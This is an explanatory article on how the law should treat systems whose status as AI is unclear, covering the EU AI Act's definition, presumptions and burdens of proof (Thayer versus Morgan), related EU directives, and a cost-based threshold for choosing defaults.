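# Default presumptions when it is unclear whether a system counts as AI

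## Why it can be unclear whether a system is AI

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to systems that meet their definitions. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates "AI systems" and places its heaviest duties on those in its high-risk category. Lawmakers elsewhere have written rules for "bots", "autonomous vehicles" and "frontier models", the most capable general models of their day. A system's *status* is whether it falls in such a category. Nobody disputes the status of a chatbot that runs on a large language model, but specialists who have looked closely still disagree about credit scores, medical risk calculators and the software that public authorities use to pick out files for checking.

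While people disagree about whether a system is AI, a rule still has to treat it one way or the other. The *default* is the status a rule assigns to a system until someone establishes a different one. A legislature can set the default explicitly, for example through a *presumption*, under which proof of one fact (a supplier fitted the software to data) counts as proof of another (the software is an AI system) unless somebody shows otherwise. If the legislature does not set a default, the ordinary rules of proof supply one.

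In a hypothetical case, a city buys a tool that scores claims for welfare benefits, and officials check high-scoring claims for fraud. The vendor sells it as a "rules engine". Its weights, the numbers that fix how much each detail of a claim adds to the score, come from a statistical fit to past cases done years ago, and nobody has changed them since. The code is a trade secret. In the AI Act's vocabulary, the vendor is the *provider*, the party that develops a system or supplies it under its own name, and the city is the *deployer*, the party that uses it. Whether the tool counts as AI matters a good deal because the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list the evaluation of people's eligibility for public benefits among the high-risk uses.

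### Meaning, facts and capability

Three things can prevent the city from determining whether the tool is AI. The first is that the definition may be vague. Even if the vendor published every line of code, a lawyer could still wonder whether a fixed formula "infers" anything, which is the word the AI Act uses. More facts about the tool would not help, because a court, official guidance or an amendment would have to clarify what the word means.

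The facts needed to classify a system may be hidden from outsiders. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell whether the weights behind them came from a statistical fit or from a committee of caseworkers who agreed that a missing payslip is worth ten points. The vendor knows, so the remedy is disclosure. Courts have begun to face this problem. In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), a Sofia court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a judge may demand "the black box data, the source code and the algorithm" from a mobile operator whose software had generated disputed phone bills.

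It may also be unclear whether a system is AI because nobody, including the developer, has measured what it can do. Testing can fix this. The problem matters most for categories that depend on capability, such as frontier models, but it also affects the benefits tool. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude from the definition any system whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" could match. To find out whether the tool is that simple, someone has to run both the tool and a crude rule, such as one that flags every claim above the average amount, on the same old cases and compare the results.

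It can be unclear whether a system is AI because the legal definition is vague or because facts about the system are missing, and solving one problem doesn't solve the other. A judge who has the source code still has to decide what "infers" means. If the system uses a secret formula, the judge also needs to know where its weights came from, however precise the definition is.

### The EU definition

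Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system in one sentence, which the Commission divides into seven elements. The vendor's tool easily meets most of them.

| Element | The Commission's reading | The benefits tool |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Hardware and software that compute; quantum and biological computers count | Yes |
| Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy | Some independence from human involvement; a system that turns typed-in data into an output by itself has enough | Yes: staff enter the claim and the software produces the score |
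| May exhibit adaptiveness after deployment | Self-learning during use; optional, because of the word "may" | No, but this does not exclude it |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Goals that the developer encodes or that an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour | Yes: to estimate the chance of fraud |
| Infers from its input how to generate outputs | The developer used machine learning, or techniques that reason from encoded knowledge | In dispute |
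| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Four broad types, with more or less human involvement | Yes: a prediction |
| Outputs can influence physical or virtual environments | Effects on objects, or on digital spaces and data flows | Yes: a high score sets off a check |

The Commission divides a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, and an element present in one phase need not persist in the other. A formula that only multiplies and adds today may therefore have met the inference element years ago, when the vendor fitted it. This weakens the vendor's best argument, which is that a fixed formula learns nothing.

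Villalobos-Quesada, in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* (2026), applied the seven elements of the Act's definition to SPIDeRR, a questionnaire tool that estimates a person's probability of rheumatic disease. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weighs several factors to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Researchers chose the factors, and a fitting procedure set the weights, which then stayed fixed. Four of the elements (machine, objectives, outputs, influence) excluded almost nothing, since a rule-based spell checker or a tax calculator meets them too. The tool's status therefore depended on autonomy and inference. SPIDeRR showed both to some degree during development but very little in use, when a person could do the calculations by hand. Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how much of either is enough, and Villalobos-Quesada could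 not reach a firm conclusion on whether the tool is an AI system.

### What the guidelines leave outside

Recital 12 of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, excludes software that runs solely on rules that people wrote. This is why "rules engine" is a useful thing for a vendor to print on a brochure. The Commission goes further and describes four groups of systems that fall outside the definition, or may do so, even though some of them infer "in a narrow manner":

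- systems that improve mathematical optimisation, such as a learned shortcut inside a weather simulation or a program that allocates a satellite's bandwidth
- basic data processing, such as a database filter, an ordinary spreadsheet or a sales dashboard
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules
- simple prediction, such as a forecast that tomorrow will be as warm as last week's average.

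The benefits tool does not clearly fit any of these categories, and the entry on optimisation has caused confusion. The Commission's description of that exclusion mentions established optimisation methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that systems using logistic regression were excluded. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) took the same view and noted that this would affect credit scoring, where regression is common. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties disagrees. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) reads the exclusion as covering only the use of such methods to make computations run better, so a regression that helps decide who receives public benefits is not excluded.

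ICCL is probably right. The Commission's examples are all shortcuts inside a larger calculation, and it distinguishes adjustments that improve computing performance from adjustments to a decision-making model. Villalobos-Quesada also doubts that the Commission meant to exclude regression as such. But a vendor who wanted to stay outside the Act could quote the sentence in good faith.

The same vendor could also cite the Commission's view that long and settled use is a sign that a system does only basic data processing, as the city's tool is old. ICCL objects that a system's age has nothing to do with whether it infers. This seems right, since on the Commission's test two identical formulas could differ in status because one went on sale earlier. The vendor could also cite the exclusion for simple prediction, which depends on a system's performance, though the Commission sets no performance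 threshold.

The law firm Linklaters complained in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, written on the February 2025 version of the guidelines, that the Commission could have taken a more practical course by announcing a presumption that, for the time being, only certain types of technology, including machine learning, are AI. The Commission kept to the elements of the definition instead. In the July 2025 text, it rules out any automatic determination or exhaustive list, and notes that the guidelines are not binding because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A presumption in the guidelines would not have bound a court either, but it would have given firms and regulators a starting point. For the benefits tool, the question would have changed from what "infers" means to whether anyone fitted the weights to data, provided the Commission had also made clear that a fitted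 regression counts as machine learning.

Linklaters doubted that the vagueness matters much in practice, because the technology behind the most heavily regulated uses will often be AI under any definition. The Dutch probation service is a counterexample.

### A dispute over a probation score

The Dutch probation service has used a formula called OxRec since 2018 to estimate the chance that a suspect or convict will reoffend. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026), in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk use of algorithms"), counted more than 43,500 uses a year. OxRec combines thirteen facts about a person, including age, income and a score for their neighbourhood. Researchers derived the weights from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners using Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. The weights have not changed since 2016.

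The probation service told the inspectorate that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning. The inspectorate replied that the Act makes continued learning optional, and went through the seven elements of its definition. On inference, it reasoned that the Swedish records were labelled with who reoffended and when, and that learning from labelled records to predict new cases is supervised machine learning. It concluded that three other scores, for sex offenders, fell outside the definition because people had devised the rules for calculating them.

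Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), find the reasoning on OxRec plausible at first sight but the contrast with the other three scores unconvincing, since those also rest on statistical research. They see no difference in principle between statistics and machine learning. Computer scientists call a common type of spam filter machine learning, although it is about as simple as OxRec, while criminologists may call a comparable formula statistics. A broad reading of "infers" could turn the Act into a law on statistics, affecting schools, lenders and hospitals in ways its drafters presumably did not intend. A narrow reading would exclude a score that can affect a person's liberty, even though it is used in a field that the Act expressly lists as high-risk.

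Only the Court of Justice can choose between the two. One case that touches on classification concerns software behind an expert's report in a Bulgarian insurance dispute. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* still listed it as pending in August 2026. According to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026), the program simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The referring court describes the program as software that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence", which leaves open whether it is AI.

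### The default in a silent law

The AI Act has no rule on what to assume when it is unclear whether a system is an AI system. But a regulator who wants to penalise the system's vendor must ordinarily prove the facts that bring the system under the Act. Lawyers call this the burden of persuasion, and the party who carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The same party usually also has the burden of production, which means it must first present some evidence.

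Suppose the regulator opens a case against the vendor with only a sample of scores and a brochure in which the tool is called a "rules engine". The vendor cites the brochure and declines to show the code. Unless the regulator has powers to obtain the code and uses them, the evidence is at best evenly balanced, so the regulator loses and the tool counts as ordinary software. The default in a law that sets no presumption is therefore "not AI". This default favours the vendor, who knows whether the tool is AI, although no legislator may ever have argued for it or voted on it.

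Burdens of proof concern facts. When the doubt is about what a statute means, a judge has to decide regardless of what the parties prove. But a judge decides only when somebody brings a case, and until then the provider or deployer acts on its own reading. In the case of OxRec, the formula was public, and the probation service and the inspectorate disagreed only about the law. The probation service concluded that OxRec was not AI, so it did not prepare for the Act's duties, most of which the inspectorate expected to apply to it from August 2030. The inspectorate also found that faulty software had produced wrong OxRec predictions since 2018. It estimated that without the flaws about 21% of cases would have been in a different risk category, usually a higher one. The Act came too late to prevent those errors, but it sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, and an organisation that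 believes the Act does not apply to it has no reason under the Act to check whether it meets them.

Some organisations do the opposite and comply just in case. Villalobos-Quesada has seen this in academic research, cites a Dutch non-profit's advice to "err on the side of caution", and warns that this puts burdens on simple statistical tools that may serve no purpose. A law that sets no default can therefore lead cautious users of harmless formulas to take on duties they may not owe, while a vendor with a secret formula and persuasive marketing takes on none.

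### Regulating behaviour instead

The legal scholars Casey and Lemley (2020) argue in *You Might Be a Robot* that legislatures should avoid defining robots or AI wherever possible. They think there may be no right definition to find, because the technologies are too varied and change too fast, and even a careful definition soon covers too much, too little or the wrong thing.

Their examples include definitions that are too broad and ones that are too narrow. California's legislature wanted to stop social media bots from posing as people, but it defined "bot" so broadly that a person with a smartphone might qualify. This is *over-inclusion*, the application of a rule to things it has no good reason to cover. The US federal safety standards for motor vehicles presume a human driver, so they may keep machines off the road even once machines are the best drivers. Stanford CIS's *Bots of the Internet,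 Reveal Yourselves!* records another example from Ryan Calo, also a legal scholar. Nevada passed an early law on driverless cars, and luxury carmakers protested that its loose definition covered features already in their vehicles. The state had to replace the definition. Make's *News from the Future* (2011) quoted the original wording, which covered a vehicle that uses "artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates" to drive itself without a human's active intervention.

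Casey and Lemley propose regulating conduct instead of the kind of thing that engages in it. Where the law must distinguish robots from other things, they favor doing so case by case, using six functional criteria that they think courts are better placed than legislators to apply. If a written definition is unavoidable, they want it to be short-lived and written by regulators, who can revise it more easily.

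The advice works well for the benefits tool. A city council could bar officials from opening a fraud check based on a score without giving the claimant the reasons for it. The rule would cover a neural network, a regression and a clerk's paper checklist alike, so calling the tool a "rules engine" would not exempt it. It would also remove the awkward line between OxRec and the three sex-offender scores. Verbs can be unclear too, and someone would have to decide whether sorting claims by amount is "scoring". But officials can usually observe what they do with a claim, whereas they cannot see how a vendor arrived at its weights.

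### Where status cannot be avoided

Case-by-case judgement suits a court that looks back at a known system and a known event. Some duties come too early for that.

A city clerk who must enter high-risk AI systems in a public register has to know on the day of purchase whether a new tool is one. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported on 70 government organisations, which named 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. According to DataGuidance, only 5% of these were in the national algorithm register. Only high-risk systems had to be registered, so the figure does not show widespread non-compliance. Finding out how many of the missing systems should have been registered would require settling the status of each. The count also leaves out any system that its users did not regard as AI.

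Licensing raises the same difficulty. Nevada's definition mattered because the bill required the motor vehicle department to authorise autonomous vehicles on the highways and create a licence endorsement for the people who operated them. Licensing officials, and drivers who want to stay within the law, need to know beforehand which cars meet the definition.

Some duties are meant to prevent harm, and a vendor cannot perform them retroactively. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, govern their data, keep logs and design for human oversight. If the status of the benefits tool first comes up when a claimant sues over a wrongful fraud check, three years after the city switched the tool on, the vendor may never have kept the logs that would show how the tool scored the claim.

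## Presumptions and the burden of proof

A legislature that wants vendors of benefits tools to keep logs from the first day could pass a law presuming that such tools are AI. For example, when a public authority uses software to score people, the law could require officials and courts to assume that someone fitted the software's weights to data, which makes it an AI system, unless the vendor shows that people set the weights by hand. The *basic fact* is that a public authority scores people with the software, which the regulator can prove with a few score sheets. The *presumed fact* is that someone fitted the weights to data, which outsiders cannot see. *Rebuttal* means showing that the presumed fact is false for this tool. The vendor might produce the minutes of a meeting at which caseworkers agreed on ten points for a missing payslip.

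A regulator needs no special rule to infer one fact from another. If a system's scores contain odd decimals, an inspector may conclude that a computer chose the weights, since a committee would probably have picked round numbers. Another inspector may think the decimals prove nothing. An ordinary inference is only as strong as the evidence behind it, and the decision-maker is free to reject it. The commentary to North Dakota Courts' *Rule 301. Presumptions in a Civil Case Generally* (2014) explains that a presumption, by contrast, requires the decision-maker to draw the conclusion until someone disproves it.

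Some presumptions, called conclusive, cannot be rebutted. The North Dakota Courts and the textbook chapter *§ 5.10. Key Points* regard them as statements of substantive law rather than presumptions. If the legislature made its presumption about scoring tools conclusive, the minutes of the caseworkers' meeting would be irrelevant. The law would cover all software that public authorities use to score people, whether or not anyone had fitted it to data. That might be a sensible law, but it would be clearer if it said directly that it covers all such software.

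### Acting before the facts are settled

In *On Presumption* (1983), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit treated presumptions as rules for action rather than belief. On her account, a presumption directs people to proceed as if one thing is true, given that another is, unless and until they have sufficient reason to think otherwise. Such rules are useful when people have to act before they can find out the truth and when delaying would itself amount to a decision.

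The city clerk who keeps the public register of AI systems is in this position on the day the city buys the tool. Under the presumption, the clerk enters the tool in the register without having to believe that it is AI, and the vendor starts keeping logs. Neither has to wait for a court to decide what the tool is. If the vendor later produces the minutes, the clerk deletes the entry.

On this account, a presumption can be reasonable even when the presumed fact is not especially likely, because someone who must act without knowing the facts may sensibly risk the less harmful mistake. But the account leaves open how much evidence is enough to displace a presumption, and what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence scholars have argued about these questions for more than a century.

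### Thayer and Morgan

Suppose the vendor's only response to the presumption is that one of its engineers remembers a workshop where caseworkers chose the weights. The engineer is honestly mistaken, because the caseworkers chose only which details of a claim to count, and the weights were fitted statistically afterwards. The regulator's only evidence is its score sheets, with their odd decimals.

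James Bradley Thayer, an American scholar of evidence law who wrote in the 1890s, held that a presumption places only the burden of production on the other side. The presumption disappears once that side brings forward evidence that could support a finding in its favour, so lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory. The engineer's statement is enough to remove the presumption, and the regulator must then persuade the decision-maker with its evidence alone. If the decision-maker finds the statement and the decimals equally convincing, the regulator loses and the tool counts as ordinary software.

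Some decades later, Edmund Morgan thought this effect too "slight and evanescent". On his view, the presumption moves the burden of persuasion to the vendor, which must show that people more likely than not set the weights by hand. With the same statement and score sheets, the vendor loses and the tool counts as AI.

| What the vendor produces | Thayer | Morgan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | AI system | AI system |
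| The engineer's statement, which the decision-maker finds as convincing as the regulator's evidence | Ordinary software | AI system |
| The engineer's statement, which the decision-maker does not believe | Depends on whether the score sheets are persuasive by themselves | AI system |
| Records that convince the decision-maker that caseworkers set the weights | Ordinary software | Ordinary software |

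The second row matters because a decision-maker with only one statement and a few score sheets may be unable to form a view at all, and then the party with the burden loses. If decision-makers could put an exact number on the chance that someone fitted the weights, the row would matter only when that number was 50%, which would hardly ever happen. The vendor also has more reason to search its archive under Morgan's theory than under Thayer's, because it has to keep looking until it has something persuasive. Under Thayer's, it can stop once it has one credible statement, which removes the presumption.

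The US Supreme Court proposed Morgan's version for the federal courts. The House of Representatives preferred a compromise in which the presumption would remain as evidence for the jury to weigh. A Senate committee objected that this would confuse juries, and noted that California had repealed a similar rule "after 93 troublesome years". The Senate's text prevailed. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 301*, the party facing a presumption has to produce evidence, but the burden of persuasion stays with whoever had it at the start. Courts and commentators regard this as essentially Thayer's view, according to the textbook chapter *§ 5.05 Federal Rule 301*.

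Under the federal rule, even after contrary evidence, a judge may still tell jurors that they may infer the presumed fact from the basic fact, according to the congressional notes printed in the U.S. Code. In the benefits case, a jury could still conclude from the score sheets that someone had fitted the weights, but it would no longer have to.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 301. Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings* shifts only the burden of production, while neighbouring North Dakota's rule shifts the burden of persuasion. In *Dick v. New York Life Insurance* (1959), the US Supreme Court applied North Dakota's presumption that a death is accidental, so to avoid paying, the insurer had to prove that a fatal gunshot was suicide. A legislature that writes "presumed" into an AI law without specifying which burden shifts therefore leaves that choice to whichever rule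 of evidence applies.

### Reasons for a presumption

Lawmakers usually justify a presumption by probability, access to evidence or social policy, and often by a mixture of these. The North Dakota Courts give the example of a posted letter, which the law presumes to have arrived. Most letters do arrive, and the sender has few other ways to prove it. The presumption that a child born within a marriage is legitimate rests largely on policy, because lawmakers did not want children to suffer for what their parents did.

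All three reasons could justify a presumption about the benefits tool, but they need different kinds of support. An argument from probability depends on the share of public-sector scoring tools whose weights come from a statistical fit. If that share is nine in ten, the presumption will seldom be wrong, but if it is three in ten, the presumption needs another justification, such as the harm a wrongful fraud check does to someone who depends on benefits. An argument from access depends instead on who has the evidence.

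### Should the party with the facts carry the burden?

The case for placing the burden on the vendor has five premises:

1. The tool's status depends on facts about how someone built it.
2. The vendor has those facts, or can get them much more cheaply than the regulator can.
3. If the regulator carries the burden, the vendor can win by keeping quiet, whatever the facts are.
4. If the vendor carries the burden and the tool is not AI, the vendor can show this at a reasonable cost.
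5. Rules of proof should make outcomes match the facts as often as possible without asking too much of either side.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, applies similar reasoning to people who find work through apps. According to its preamble, the platforms "have a complete overview of all factual elements" that determine whether someone is an employee, including the algorithms, and should therefore carry the burden of proof when they deny that status.

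The vendor's access to evidence is a good reason to make it produce some, but a weaker reason to rule against it when the evidence is evenly balanced. Once the vendor has handed over the code and the development records, it no longer knows more than the regulator, so a rule that resolves the remaining doubt against it must rest on probability or policy. The committee that drafted the Morgan version of the federal rule disagreed, and thought that all the reasons for creating a presumption called for shifting the burden of persuasion. The committee has a point in practice, because vendors seldom hand over everything. If one engineer's statement is enough to rebut the presumption, the regulator still lacks the facts, and shifting the burden puts pressure on the vendor to supply them. A power to demand documents can serve the same purpose. The Platform Work Directive shifts the burden, and its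 preamble also calls for courts and authorities to be able to order platforms to disclose evidence, even if it is confidential.

A party may also have all the facts and still be unable to prove its case. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi et al., 2022) examines the difficulties an expert would face in proving fault or defect in cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. Even if the defendant cooperated and provided documentation, training data and logs, the difficulties remained considerable because the systems are opaque and unpredictable and work from correlations. Whether a system counts as AI is often easier to prove than fault, because development records may well show whether someone fitted its weights to data, while there may be no record of why a drone misjudged a gust of wind.

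The argument does not apply to the city, which knows no more about the weights than the regulator does. It has only the scores and the brochure. If the city carries the burden of proof, it will lose because the vendor kept quiet, however diligent the city is. Buyers with some bargaining power can reasonably be expected to insist on seeing the records before they sign for a tool they have chosen, but that only helps with future purchases, not with a tool the city already has.

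It makes more sense to divide the burden according to what each party knows. The city can explain how its officials use the scores, and the vendor can explain where the weights came from. Similarly, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), allows courts to require defendants to disclose only the relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". In the dispute over OxRec, the Dutch reoffending score, the formula was public, so access to evidence gave no reason to put the burden on either side.

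The vendor might also object that it has to prove a negative, that nobody fitted the weights to data. Whether this is unfair depends on how much the negative covers. The benefits tool has a limited number of weights, and the vendor can account for them by proving something positive, such as that caseworkers set each one at a meeting on a known date. Nor does the vendor need to be certain. Under North Dakota's rule, a party facing a presumption has to show only that the presumed fact is more likely false than true. A firm would have a much harder task if it had to prove that no instructions could make its system perform some dangerous task, because it could never finish testing. A presumption about what a system can do is therefore fair only if the law also specifies a form of rebuttal that a firm can complete.

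### Promissory notes

US securities law has a presumption about status that addresses a vague category more than hidden facts. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 includes "any note" (a note is a written promise to repay money) in its definition of a security. Congress was concerned with investments, but people also sign notes when they take out a mortgage or buy furniture on credit.

In *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether notes sold by a farmers' cooperative in Arkansas and Oklahoma were securities. The cooperative had sold the notes under the name "Investment Program". When it filed for bankruptcy in 1984, over 1,600 people held notes worth a total of $10 million. A group of them sued the cooperative's auditor for securities fraud and won $6.1 million at trial. An appeals court reversed the judgment because it found that the notes were not securities.

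The Supreme Court began with a presumption that every note is a security. A party can rebut it by showing that a note strongly resembles one of the kinds that courts have already placed outside the category, such as home mortgages, consumer credit and bank loans for a firm's current operations. To judge the resemblance, a court looks at four factors:

- the reasons a reasonable buyer and seller would have for the deal
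- how widely the seller offers the notes, and whether people trade them
- what the investing public would reasonably expect
- whether something else, such as another regulatory scheme, already reduces the risk.

Courts can use the same factors to add a new kind of note to the list of exceptions. The Court held that the cooperative's notes were securities because the cooperative had sold them to raise capital, offered them to its 23,000 members and to outsiders, and advertised them as investments, and because neither collateral nor insurance protected the buyers.

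Reaching that result did not require anyone to uncover hidden facts. The presumption gave judges a starting point for interpreting a word that could be read too broadly, and they could then apply the list and the factors. OxRec raised a similar problem. A comparable AI rule could presume that any formula fitted to data is an AI system unless it strongly resembles an item on a list of exceptions. The European Commission's guidelines already contain such a list, but no such presumption. Under that rule, the probation service would have had to argue that a score affecting a suspect's liberty is like a sales dashboard, one of the listed exceptions.

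A presumption about AI would need a more carefully chosen basic fact than the one in *Reves*. Lenders have ordinary commercial reasons to call a note a note, but a vendor loses nothing by calling a fitted formula a "rules engine". The presumption should therefore start from a fact that doesn't depend on the vendor's label, such as whether the formula was fitted to data or how its scores are used.

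### Platform workers

The Platform Work Directive sets a presumption about people's employment status rather than about software. Food-delivery and ride-hailing platforms often classify the people who work through them as self-employed, which can leave them without a minimum wage or sick pay. Under the directive, once a court or authority finds facts "indicating direction and control", it must presume that the person is an employee, whatever the contract calls the relationship. To rebut the presumption, the platform must prove that the person is not an employee, so the burden of persuasion shifts to the platform, as Morgan argued it should. Member states need not apply the presumption in tax, criminal or social security cases, and it covers only the period from 2 December 2026.

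The presumption is weak because its basic fact, direction and control, is what courts commonly treat as the mark of employment. A rider who can show it has nearly won without the presumption. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal would have been easier to use, since it listed five signs of control and required only two. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *Implementing the presumption of employment of the Platform Work Directive* (2025) traces how the presumption became less central to the reform as the EU's institutions negotiated and the platforms lobbied. The final text still requires national rules to make proof easier for workers, so a government could choose simple triggers. Legislators could make the same mistake with AI by writing a presumption that applies only after the regulator has shown that a system "infers", which would not make the regulator's task any easier.

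All but four member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 to write the presumption into national law, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws, and that about half of the remaining 24 countries were debating legislation. The fourth country is probably Lithuania, which appears with the other three among the keywords of Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* ("Only four countries met the deadline to protect food couriers, taxi drivers and parcel carriers").

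Germany had published no draft by late September, when the Bundesrat, which represents the states, asked the government for a bill (Eurofound, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). The Czech government published a draft, and Szabová expected its key provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027 (*Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). On the day of the deadline, a vice-president of the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). A directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company, so in countries that are late, a rider who sues a platform has to rely on the presumption in existing national law, if there is one.

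### Defective products

The revised Product Liability Directive counts all software as a product, whether or not it is AI, and excludes only free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A person injured by a product must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume the defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence that it must disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

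Another presumption deals with technical complexity. If, even after disclosure, the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving a defect or its link to the damage, the court must presume the missing element, provided that the claimant shows it is likely. This would add little in a legal system where claimants only have to show that their account is more likely than not. Many continental courts require the judge to be closer to fully convinced, and there the presumption lowers the standard of proof. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

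The help is narrower than what platform workers get. A rider only has to show signs of control, not that the evidence is unusually difficult. Hacker's *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023) called the Commission's 2022 proposals on liability "half-hearted" because they relied on disclosure and a few narrow presumptions, and much of that criticism still applies to the adopted directive. Hacker wanted general presumptions of defect and causation for systems that rank and reject people, such as credit scores. The benefits tool is similar, but a claimant who lost a month's payments through a faulty score could not use the directive, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, but not financial loss alone.

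Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law, and it applies only to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December. The new presumptions therefore have no case law yet. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which puts the burden of proving a defect on the injured person, although the EU's Court of Justice has eased that burden. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes two rulings. In 2015 the court accepted that pacemakers from a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. In a 2017 vaccine case, it allowed national courts to rely on "serious, specific and consistent" presumptions about defect and causation, even without scientific consensus.

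## Setting the default by the cost of each error

Any default a legislature sets for benefits tools will sometimes be wrong. If the law presumes that the tools are AI, the vendor of a hand-made checklist pays for logs and risk assessments that do no good. If it presumes that they are ordinary software, some fitted formulas keep flagging the wrong claimants and nobody checks them. A little algebra turns Ullmann-Margalit's idea of risking the less harmful mistake into a threshold.

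### The threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a system is AI, given what officials know before anyone has looked inside it. Let *L* be the net loss from leaving a real AI system unregulated, and *C* the cost of regulating a system that is not AI. A presumption of AI is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. The opposite presumption has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. A legislature that wants to keep the expected cost down should presume AI when

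*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *C* is 30,000 euros and *L* is 270,000. The threshold is 30,000 / 300,000, or 10%. Take 100 tools, of which 12 are AI. Presuming they are all AI wastes 88 × 30,000 euros, about 2.6 million. Presuming none of them is AI loses 12 × 270,000 euros, about 3.2 million. The presumption of AI is therefore the better choice, even though it is wrong about 88 of the 100 tools.

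Real costs may be much higher. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, cites a 2021 estimate of 216,000 to 319,000 euros for a 50-person firm's first year with one product. Costs in that range would raise the threshold to around a half if *L* stayed the same.

*L* has to be a net figure because regulating a real AI system costs money too. If the duties cost its vendor 30,000 euros and avert 300,000 euros of harm, *L* is 270,000. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, makes a similar subtraction for licences, where the gain from stopping a harmful activity is the harm avoided minus the benefit its owner loses. When a duty costs the same for AI and non-AI systems, the threshold is that cost divided by the harm the duty averts from a real AI system.

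Philosophers of law derive standards of proof in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* shows that if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 90%. The illustrative AI figures reverse that ratio, so the threshold is 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the usual civil standard. The encyclopedia notes that this simple version leaves out the benefits of correct decisions. This omission is harmless here as long as *L* and *C* each measure the difference between regulating a system and leaving the same system alone.

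### Adding rebuttal

The calculation so far assumes that the vendor of a non-AI tool must pay the full 30,000 euros. If the vendor can instead prove that the tool is not AI for 3,000 euros, a wrong presumption costs only 3,000 euros, and the threshold falls to 3,000 / 273,000, or about 1.1%.

Vendors of real AI systems will also try to rebut the presumption. If half of them succeed with false rebuttals, the presumption prevents only half the loss, or an average of 135,000 euros per real AI system. The threshold then rises to about 2.2%, ignoring what those vendors spend on their rebuttals.

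Honest vendors may also fail to rebut the presumption, perhaps because they lost the minutes of the meeting at which caseworkers chose the weights. If one in five pays for a rebuttal and still has to comply, a wrong presumption costs an average of 9,000 euros, which is 3,000 for the attempt plus a fifth of the 30,000 for compliance. Together with the false rebuttals, this brings the threshold to about 6%. That is still below the original 10%, so even a fairly unreliable procedure makes the presumption easier to defend.

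The same reasoning applies to how convincing a rebuttal should be. Once the vendor has presented its evidence, that evidence is already paid for, and officials again risk either wasting 30,000 euros or losing 270,000. They should therefore release the tool only if the chance that it is AI has dropped below 10%. Under North Dakota's rule of evidence, they would release it at anything under 50%. A legislature that presumes AI because missed systems are so costly, but accepts rebuttal on the ordinary civil standard, gives the same mistake two different values.

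### A different default for each duty

*C* and *L* depend on what the law requires of a system, so the threshold does too.

| Duty (illustrative figures) | Cost if the system is not AI | Net loss averted if it is | Presume AI when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in a public register | €500 | €50,000 | about 1% |
| Logs and risk management | €30,000 | €270,000 | 10% |
| Licence before use | €2 million | €500,000 | 80% |

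The licence in the last row costs 2 million euros and prevents 2.5 million euros of harm. If it prevented only 500,000 euros of harm in total, it would be a waste even for a system that was certainly AI.

If the benefits tool has a 30% chance of being AI, the city should register it and the vendor should keep logs, but nobody should need a licence. A law with one default for all three duties would have to add up the costs and the losses, which gives a threshold of about 71%. The tool would then be exempt from registration and logging too, although each is worthwhile by itself. A law could instead treat the tool as AI for the register and as ordinary software for the licence, even if that may look odd. The Platform Work Directive's presumption of employment similarly need not extend to every area of law.

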